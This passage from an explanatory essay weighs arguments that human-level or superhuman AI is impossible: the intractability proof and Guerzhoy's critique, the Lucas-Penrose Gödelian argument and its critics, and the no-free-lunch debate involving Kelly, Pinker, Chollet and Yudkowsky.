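This procedure gives the learner data that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this is the proof's mistake. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Guerzhoy quotes the appendix of the paper containing the proof, where the learner succeeds "regardless of the distribution".

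But a learner could be good at human behaviour and useless at everything else. On a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, it might find nothing even in the perfect case, so the procedure would give the wrong answer. That would not be a contradiction, because nobody assumed the learner could handle such data. The multiplication trick likewise fails if the machine can only square numbers below ten, since computing 7 × 5 requires squaring 12.

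Guerzhoy's example of an obviously learnable task is telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a learner gets 999 labelled images, computes the average brightness of each, and sets its threshold midway between the brightest image labelled "below" and the dimmest labelled "above". It can misclassify only new images whose brightness falls between those two, which on average is at most one image in 500. The task is easier for this learner because its designer programmed it to use averages, but a learner that has to discover how much each pixel matters can also learn the task efficiently.

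Replacing "human behaviour" with "brightness labels" throughout the proof leaves the mathematics unchanged, because the proof relies only on a computer being able to sample from D quickly. So if the proof showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, it would also show that brightness labels are, which is false. Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks were already learning to classify in 2012.

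The proof does show that, if the usual assumptions about NP hold, every efficient learner fails on some distribution. It doesn't follow that every efficient learner fails on the same distribution, let alone that human behaviour is such a distribution. The order of "every" and "some" matters here, as it did for machines and tasks. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, roughly speaking, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

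The low bar makes the problem worse, because the real human distribution seems to be easy to learn at that level. The sentence "Sorry, could you say that again?" has 32 characters, which take up 256 bits in a standard encoding. There are about 10⁷⁷ strings of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if 10²⁴ of them were things a person might say in a given conversation, a random choice would succeed only once in 10⁵³ tries. Suppose that asking someone to repeat themselves is a natural response in one conversation out of ten. Then a program that always gives this response scores 10% and easily meets the success condition, though nobody would call it human-like. A higher bar would exclude this program, but would not connect the proof any more closely to human data.

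For the same reason, the theorem does not set a lower limit on how hard the task is for real engineers. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data and requiring very little of the result. But as Guerzhoy points out, they also made it harder, because the learner in the proof must handle any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

### The worst case and the typical case

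NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy compares the theorem with a result about satisfiability (SAT), an NP-hard problem in logic. An instance of SAT is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and the task is to find out whether some way of making each letter true or false meets all of them. With 100 letters, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities.

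If no condition has more than two parts, however, the problem is easy, because when one part is false the other must be true. For example, if the conditions are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C", and A is true, then the second condition forces C to be true, the third forces B to be false, and all three hold. A program can follow this chain and, if it reaches a contradiction, go back and try A as false. When a condition has three parts, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply.

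Showing that a particular SAT instance is hard requires looking at that instance, and showing that human behaviour is intractable to learn likewise requires facts about human behaviour. A proof that most distributions are hard to learn wouldn't be enough, because human behaviour is not drawn at random from all possible distributions. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess and their sentences mostly follow a grammar, and a learner can exploit this structure.

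Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. According to Guerzhoy, they imply that this restriction is significant, but it excludes too little. It allows distributions in which people mostly speak in ungrammatical strings, and ones in which a cryptographic function as unlearnable as a good cipher generates the behaviour.

### Could someone repair the proof?

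Guerzhoy leaves open whether a better proof exists, but describes three barriers to one. The first is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour. A reduction to the real problem would have to turn each Perfect-vs-Chance instance into a set of human situations and responses that fit this distribution, and nobody can prove that they fit without a definition.

One could try to avoid this problem by considering only part of human behaviour, but a second barrier is that this part must be both unlearnable and worth learning. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so some of their behaviour may be as hard to predict as a cipher. But human working memory is small, and people usually need pen and paper for such work. The task may become much easier to learn if the data include what they write down along the way, and it becomes artificial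 if the data leave this out. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once, but a machine can be human-like without predicting them, because other people can't predict them either. Guerzhoy also suspects that the complex algorithms people carry out mostly exist as computer code already, and a learner could find that code in its training data.

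The remaining barrier is inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no bias helps with every problem, but for any particular problem some bias does. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy knows of no proof that it is impossible to find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, though perhaps nobody ever will.

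An extreme case shows why such a proof would be difficult. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learner" that ignored its data and printed that program would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but it exists, and a problem is intractable only if no efficient method exists. So this type of hardness proof can't work for a single fixed distribution generated by a program. A useful result would have to account for what engineers know at the start and how much data and computing power they have.

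### How the claim has changed since

The theorem's first two authors, van Rooij and Guest, later repeated it in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without answering this objection. They treat it as established that nobody can feasibly train a machine to human-level cognition, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. Even a sound proof of NP-hardness would not support that comparison, because it would describe how the work grows as situations get longer without limit, but not how many years it would take for situations of the length that people actually face.

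Their preprint describes AI systems as "decoys" that "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition in any reliable way. In the 2026 journal version, they write that the systems "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way, which is more cautious and closer to a claim about feasibility. They also accept, in a footnote to the preprint, that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. Neither version discusses Guerzhoy's criticism, which was published in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem.

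Some of what they say does not depend on the theorem. Guest told Radboud University, where both work, that a system may predict what people do without explaining it, just as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone understood them. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but a machine can be good at a task without explaining how people do it.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a tractable procedure that provably finds its target, and that no AI company has one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But engineers often succeed without a guarantee, so the lack of a proof doesn't show that they will fail.

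### If learning to imitate people were intractable

Even if somebody repaired the proof, a program would still succeed at AI-by-Learning by doing what a person might do. A machine that proved a theorem in a way no human would ever have found would get no credit, because its output would not be in Bₛ. It could fail AI-by-Learning completely and still be better at mathematics than anyone alive. One could change the problem so that D pairs tasks with correct answers instead of human ones. The reduction would work as before, but it would still be about arbitrary data, and someone would have to show that the tasks people care about are among the hard cases.

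Ingenia also has only samples of behaviour to learn from. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia may use any means to produce the AI, but the formal problem allows only methods that use those samples and a limited amount of memory. Other methods use other information. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A machine that searches for proofs can learn from a program that checks them. An emulation would start from the structure of a brain. Any of these methods might fail for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

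Van Rooij and colleagues also consider an engineer who has the machine learn one ability at a time and then combines the results. They argue that this cannot be tractable, because the theorem rules out any tractable way to learn all of human cognition. This argument relies on the theorem applying to human cognition, so it has the same weakness. It also matters less for a fixed list of tasks. If machines can learn well-circumscribed tasks separately, as van Rooij and Guest allow, a switch like the one between M and N may be enough to combine them.

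Another question is whether the limit applies to people. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. If thinking is computation, as the theorem assumes, a child is an efficient learner of human behaviour. One reply is that a child starts with a human brain, which already has the right biases, but evolution produced that brain, so a physical process has found those biases at least once.

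Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, develops a similar point about the assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, which computer scientists write as P ≠ NP. Suppose this assumption implied that no physical process could efficiently produce organisms with human-level language. Such organisms exist, so either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. (Our existence does not rule out a fluke, since only planets where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it.) Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the fluke. A less drastic explanation is that producing such organisms was never intractable. Evolution had about four billion years and a planet full of organisms, which is far too little for a blind search through all possible programs of even modest length. This does not prove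 that learning from behaviour alone is feasible, since evolution had no human behaviour to copy, but it counts against the idea that no process could feasibly produce a human-level mind.

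## The argument that human understanding is not computable

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose deny this. Using a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, they argue that people can recognise mathematical truths which no computer program could establish. If they are right, no amount of data or computing power will produce a program that matches people at every cognitive task.

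### Gödel's theorem

The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

Gödel gave a number to every formula and every proof in a formal system, so that "proof 5,012 proves formula 88" becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can check by calculation. He then built a formula G that amounts to "no number is the number of a proof of G". If the system proved G, that proof would have a number, the system could confirm this by calculation, and so it would also prove that G is false. A consistent system can't prove both, so it contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

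This reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove that much. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which closely resembles Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. He numbers all the programs that take a whole number as input. Let A be a program for certifying that other programs run forever. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if program q would run forever on input n. A is sound, meaning that it never certifies wrongly, though it may miss some cases. Running A with the same number in both places is a procedure that takes one number as input, so it is also on the list, say as program k. If program k stopped on input k, A would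 have certified that program k runs forever on input k, which is a contradiction. So program k runs forever on input k, but A never certifies this.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
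2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

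An engineer can add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Even a machine that adds such sentences in an endless series has one, because it generates the series by a finite rule and Gödel's method therefore still applies to it. Lucas accepts that for any particular piece of human behaviour, engineers may one day build a machine that reproduces it. He denies only that one machine could reproduce every piece, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

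Lucas also grants that a machine may outdo human minds in nearly all respects. If his conclusion is correct, it would rule out a machine that is at least as good as people at every task, but not Bostrom's superintelligence.

### Turing's answer

Turing (1950) had considered this objection eleven years earlier. He imagines asking a machine whether another machine, fully described in the question, will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the two machines are related in a certain simple way, the first will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing admits that this makes people feel superior, but he doesn't think it matters much, because nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits and people often give wrong answers themselves. He adds that the person has beaten only this one machine, and another might be cleverer.

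Lucas replies to the last point that anyone who holds that the mind is a machine must say which machine, and that beating that one is enough. He compares the debate to a game in which his opponent moves first by naming a machine. His demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that a single machine could match people at every task. But Turing's other point still holds, because Lucas wins only if a person can recognise the truth of G for whatever machine the opponent names.

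### Knowing that a system is consistent

Gödel's proof establishes that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Lucas's fourth step goes further and requires a person to know that the system is consistent. That seems reasonable for a short list of familiar axioms. But in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, a review of Penrose's book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) points out that a program that reproduced a mathematician's abilities might fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Someone could read every line and still be unable to tell whether the program ever proves a falsehood. Both the reader and the program could then prove "if this program is consistent, G is true", but neither could prove G.

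Putnam accuses Lucas of confusing two statements: the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent, and a very complicated mathematical statement about one particular program. Someone may reasonably believe the first and have no idea whether the second is true.

Lucas tries to get from one to the other by noting that the program is meant to be a model of the person judging it. If people are consistent, an accurate model of them is consistent too. He thinks people may properly assert their own consistency, because Gödel's second theorem forbids only formal proofs inside the system and allows informal arguments. But if he means informal arguments that no machine could reproduce, he has assumed what he set out to prove. He also argues that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's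 Theorem* gives the obvious reply that people might have to assume this and still be inconsistent.

Putnam had suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own G, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This describes mathematicians reasonably well, but it creates another difficulty for the argument, because a program that simulates such people must be able to withdraw its earlier results. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem about colouring maps, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Lucas thinks Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a program, but Putnam says it would not. Putnam seems to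 be right, at least about the theorem in its usual form, which requires that a computer could list everything the system proves. Nobody can make such a list of a program's lasting conclusions if there is no general way to tell which of them will last.

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), which compares the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can assert it without contradiction.

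The comparison is imperfect because G is a statement of arithmetic, while Whiteley's sentence is close to the paradox "This sentence is false". Penrose objects to similar sentences about himself for that reason. Still, nobody would conclude that Lucas's readers have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. A sentence can be constructed so that one thinker cannot consistently assert it but everyone else can, and a machine with stronger axioms can likewise prove the first machine's G.

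### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic version uses the program A from above:

1. Suppose that mathematicians find out which programs run forever by following some program A.
2. Suppose they also know that A is sound.
3. Then they can construct program k, and they know that it runs forever on input k.
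4. But A never certifies this, so they know something that A cannot establish, which contradicts the first assumption.
5. Therefore, mathematicians are not following any program that they can know to be sound.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but doesn't think it threatens AI, because mathematicians might be following a sound program without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose finds this very unlikely. He argues that such a program would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on a rule whose validity they couldn't see. Chalmers objects that a whole-brain simulation would look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into that form, but one of the resulting "rules" may be about as complicated as the original program.

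In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) asks how such an unfathomable program could have arisen. He argues that natural selection would not have produced a program for advanced set theory, because our remote ancestors had no use for it. If engineers produced one by training, they would know the training procedure, and Penrose thinks they could use it to construct the corresponding formal system. Neither point is convincing. Selection could have favoured a general ability to reason, which people much later applied to set theory. Penrose himself explains mathematical understanding this way, but he thinks the general ability is non-computational. Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network, yet this does not tell them whether all its answers will be correct.

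*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ingenious argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect a program and judge it sound. In outline:

1. Suppose that all the methods of proof accessible to people amount to a formal system F. Penrose abbreviates this as "I am F".
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. If I am F, then F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", is sound as well.
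3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just established this sentence on the assumption that I am F, and whatever I can establish on that assumption, F′ can prove.
5. So F′ both can and cannot prove the sentence. The assumption was false, and I am not F.

Chalmers thinks the contradiction comes from the second step, where I take it as certain that my own reasoning is sound, and not from the assumption that my reasoning is computable. That certainty leads to a contradiction without any mention of programs. Let H be the sentence "I do not believe H". If I believed H, it would be false. I am certain that I never believe a falsehood, so I conclude that I don't believe H. But H is the claim that I don't believe it, so I have concluded that H is true, and now I do believe it. A being with a non-computable mind would have the same problem if it could do arithmetic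 and follow its own reasoning. Chalmers, who developed this point with Daryl McCullough, concludes that people may be sound but cannot be certain of it.

Penrose replies that the certainty need only cover statements that a particular program runs forever, and H is not a statement of this type. He describes an imaginary being that believes such a statement exactly when it is true and asserts nothing else. This being can trust itself completely without contradiction.

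Limited self-trust is therefore possible, but Penrose's argument needs more. Penrose reasons about the statement "I am F", which is not about whether a program runs forever, and about what I can prove using that statement. Koellner (2018) argues in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that this requires notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions, which is how paradoxes such as the one about H arise. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. Stern finds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument, but considers that argument intuitively implausible.

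Some critics of the argument share its conclusion. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's reasoning does nothing to strengthen this conviction. Feferman also quotes Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner proves a formal version of this either-or statement. Lucas and Penrose would need to rule out the second possibility, which Gödel's theorem doesn't do. Even Against Professional Philosophy, which defends the argument, concedes that it "hinges on strong epistemic assumptions" about ideal human insight.

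### Ideal mathematicians and real ones

Penrose answers the objection about human error by saying that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. Individuals make mistakes, but they can correct them against an ideal standard, and he argues that this ideal is not computable. Similarly, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the first of Koellner's two papers, compares the outputs of an "idealized human mind" with those of an idealised machine.

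But a machine only has to beat the best real human, not an idealised one. Real mathematicians tire, make errors and die after a finite number of proofs. If a machine's program filled a telephone book, none of them could in practice work out its Gödel sentence and be sure it was true. So Lucas and Penrose don't describe a contest that an actual person would win. Putnam adds that finding the program a real mathematician's brain runs would be quite different from finding one that captures ideal mathematics. If no program captures the ideal, that is a fact about our standards and needn't be a problem for physics.

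Some critics argue that, because a person's lifetime output is finite, a computer could store all of it in a table in advance. Penrose replies that the table would be absurdly large, because it would have to cover every possible question and follow-up question, and that whoever compiled it would already need to understand the answers. His reply defeats this argument, but it doesn't identify any problem that a real person can solve and a program of reasonable size cannot.

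### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose believes that physical processes in the brain produce understanding. If understanding is not computable, some of those processes must not be computable either. He expects that a still undiscovered theory uniting quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity will describe them.

In quantum theory, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, yet a measurement finds only one of them. Penrose proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so that they collapse into a single state without any measurement. Physicists usually treat the outcome as random, but Penrose suggests that it is determined in a way that no program could compute. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that these collapses occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Collapses that extended over thousands of neurons would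 adjust the connections between many of them at once and so affect what a person thinks.

The physicist Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such delicate quantum states. Penrose agrees that keeping these states intact within microtubules and across the gaps between neurons would be extraordinarily difficult, but maintains that nature has somehow managed it. Other critics pointed to colchicine, a gout drug that breaks down microtubules but leaves patients conscious. Penrose replies that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules there resist it.

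*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) found no evidence that mind or intelligence depends on quantum effects. Even an experiment that detected lasting quantum states in microtubules would give the proposal only limited support, because someone would still have to show that gravity causes the collapse, that its outcome is non-computable and that it contributes to mathematical understanding. Penrose calls his own reasons for expecting non-computability "far from conclusive". He also accepts that no experiment could detect non-computability directly, so physicists would have to confirm the new theory in other ways and then show mathematically that it is non-computable.

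Non-computable physics might not be enough to explain human understanding. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described an imaginary device now known as an oracle machine, which is a computer with an extra component, the oracle, that solves the halting problem. Copeland uses the concept against several positions in the philosophy of mind in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. Penrose says his reasoning would also show that people are not oracle machines, even ones with stronger oracles that solve the halting problem for machines with weaker ones. He infers that understanding is very mysterious. A simpler explanation is that the argument proves too much. If it works against such a wide range of mechanisms, computable or not, it probably doesn't reveal a weakness specific to computers. Chalmers's diagnosis accounts for this, because certainty about one's own soundness causes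 trouble for any reasoner.

### What success would show

If Penrose is right about both the logic and the physics, no ordinary computer could have one particular human ability, but another kind of artificial device might. If natural selection could build brains that use non-computable processes, engineers who understood those processes might build devices that use them too. Lucas similarly accepts that people might one day create a mind by building a very complicated system of electronic parts, but he says it would no longer count as a machine. Such a system could still outperform people, whether or not it is called a machine.

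Today's quantum computers would not supply the missing ability. They can solve certain problems much faster than other computers, but Grabowska and Gunia explain that they cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The kind of device Penrose has in mind would need the new physics.

Gödel's theorem implies that no single consistent system can prove every truth of arithmetic, but it doesn't prevent computers from proving any particular theorem that people can prove. Penrose nevertheless expected computers' lack of understanding to show in practice. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily and intelligently as the fictional one in *Shadows of the Mind*, and he cited a set of chess problems that separated people from computers almost completely. Language models now hold such conversations, and AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026. Strictly,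 these successes don't weaken his argument about the ideal mathematician, but they show that it is a poor guide to which tasks machines will fail at.

### An upper limit on human intelligence

Another argument from computability is directly about superintelligence. Its premise is that people keep changing as they interact with their surroundings, which could give them more computational power than any fixed program. It then places an upper limit on human-level intelligence, a class of problems that logicians call Σ₂. A typical problem in this class is to decide, for any given program, whether some input makes it run forever. The difficulty of some of these problems grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not solve them. The argument's conclusion is that such growth would not produce a superintelligence either.

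The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can fall well short of an upper limit on their abilities. The speed of light is an upper limit on how fast people can run, but a car can overtake a sprinter without reaching it. Similarly, no person has a general method for solving Σ₂ problems, so a machine doesn't need one to outperform people.

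## The argument that no single mind can be best at everything

Lucas and Penrose look for a type of task at which every machine must fail. Other sceptics don't rely on finding one. They expect machines to beat people at many tasks, but think that whatever makes a mind good at some tasks makes it worse at others, so no single machine will beat people at every task.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, wrote the best-known popular version. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, sets five claims against the idea of a superhuman AI:

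1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit how well anyone can reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

Kelly's point about progress concerns what a very intelligent machine could accomplish, not whether anyone could build one. Curing cancer, for example, takes experiments on living cells, which grow at their own pace however clever the experimenter is. His point about cost is that only something like brain tissue could think in a human way at human speed. But a machine can beat people at a task without thinking as they do, and Kelly himself expects AIs to think in alien ways.

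The main argument is that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly thinks minds follow the same engineering rule as everything else: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs, but none of them very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly predicts that AIs will likewise exceed people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

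### Whether "smarter" has a meaning

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised similar doubts in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a statistical factor called g, or general intelligence. Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people, but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. By the 1970s, simple programs could beat people at several parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but were of little use for anything else.

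Pinker is right that correlations among people may not hold among machines. A calculator excels at arithmetic but can't read. But comparing two minds doesn't require g or any other single scale. Machine M beat Ana at all three tasks in the earlier table, so she couldn't come out ahead under any weighting of the tasks.

Everyday comparisons already work like this. Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) uses the example of "stronger". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and every kind of weightlifting. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer if one is the better boxer and the other lifts more. Kelly therefore has a point about squirrels and people, since each is better at something, but that doesn't make "smarter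 than humans" meaningless when a machine is better at everything, or nearly everything.

Pinker later explained that he thinks the word "superintelligence" can be defined but, like the powers of Superman, which anyone can describe and would recognise, corresponds to no single thing in the world. Aaronson replies that whether a concept makes sense and whether physics allows it are separate questions, and he sees no reason in physics or logic to rule superintelligence out. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected people for skill at algebraic number theory. Intelligence may have a maximum, as Kelly supposes, but it would therefore be surprising if people had reached it.

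Aaronson also imagines a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things. The smartphone, which does all of them, is also a good answer to the Swiss Army knife analogy. Its camera is worse than a professional photographer's and its processor is slower than a supercomputer's, but its calculator beats every human at arithmetic.

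Pinker's remaining objection is practical. Each task in "everything" may prove as hard to automate as driving did, and some machines never get built because they aren't worth the trouble, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s. This is a reasonable caution about forecasts, but it doesn't show that a machine better at everything is impossible, and Pinker himself says that nuclear vacuum cleaners are physically possible.

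### The no-free-lunch theorem

Other sceptics appeal to a proof. In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this. The theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, concerns learners that see some answers and have to predict the rest. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on the answers it hasn't seen.

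To see why, suppose a café is either open or closed on each of three days, Monday to Wednesday. There are 2³ = 8 possible schedules, and each is a function from the three days to yes (open) or no (closed). Two learners are told whether the café opened on Monday and Tuesday, and must predict Wednesday. Copycat predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday. Optimist ignores the data and always predicts yes.

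| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Copycat predicts | Optimist predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| yes | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| yes | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
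| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No cleverer rule could do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two schedules fit, and they disagree about Wednesday. Any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If there are m inputs and the learner L has seen only some of them, then

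(1/2ᵐ) Σ err(L, f) = 1/2

where the sum runs over all 2ᵐ functions f, and err(L, f) is the share of unseen inputs that L gets wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same balance for probability distributions: for each one on which a method does well, there is an "inverse" one on which it does badly.

This gives the sceptics a valid result about dominance. Copycat beats Optimist on two schedules and loses to it on two others. Whenever two learners have the same average performance but differ at all, each must beat the other somewhere. So over all possible functions, no learner weakly dominates another, and no machine can predict every function at least as well as a person unless it always makes the same predictions as that person.

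### Our world is not an average of all worlds

The problem with this argument is that it averages over all possible situations equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that giving every situation the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all eight schedules are equally likely, knowing what happens on Monday and Tuesday doesn't help predict Wednesday.

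Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this his central point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone who thinks all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely must still give tails a 50% chance on the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Nobody reasons like that, because the real world is full of patterns.

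Suppose most cafés do the same thing every day, so that "open every day" and "closed every day" each have a 40% chance and the other six schedules share the remaining 20% equally. Copycat is now right about 87% of the time, while Optimist is still right half the time.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorem gives no reason to treat all problems as equally likely. But he adds that saying the real world is different isn't enough to determine which learner to use. A learner does well only if its assumptions match the patterns that actually occur. If most cafés opened on alternate days instead, a learner that predicted the opposite of Tuesday's outcome would be right 87% of the time and Copycat only 13%.

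Yudkowsky's reply meets this demand at least partly, because some methods suit many kinds of pattern. One is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability that the next toss lands heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This starts at 50% and is 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, a program with that number built in does best, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well after a couple of hundred tosses. The rule can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time, which the first program can't. People are more general still, because they notice when heads and tails alternate. This flexibility would be worthless in a world without patterns, but Yudkowsky argues that in ours it is why people, and not octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

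There is also evidence that the assumptions built into current AI systems suit the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks favour the simple patterns these problems tend to contain.

The theorem applies to people as well. Averaged over all possible functions, an experienced doctor and a lizard both predict no better than a coin toss. If the theorem showed that machines can't be generally better than people, it would also show that people can't be generally better than lizards. The theorem also covers only cases where the learner has to guess, and someone who knows how to multiply doesn't have to guess the product of two numbers they haven't seen before.

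### Specialised people

Chollet makes a more careful case in his later *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, and human bodies can climb Everest although they evolved for the savanna. But nobody would survive on the surface of Venus, and nearly all of the universe is just as hostile. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest one. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three and are helpless in four.

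Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes LeCun's thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

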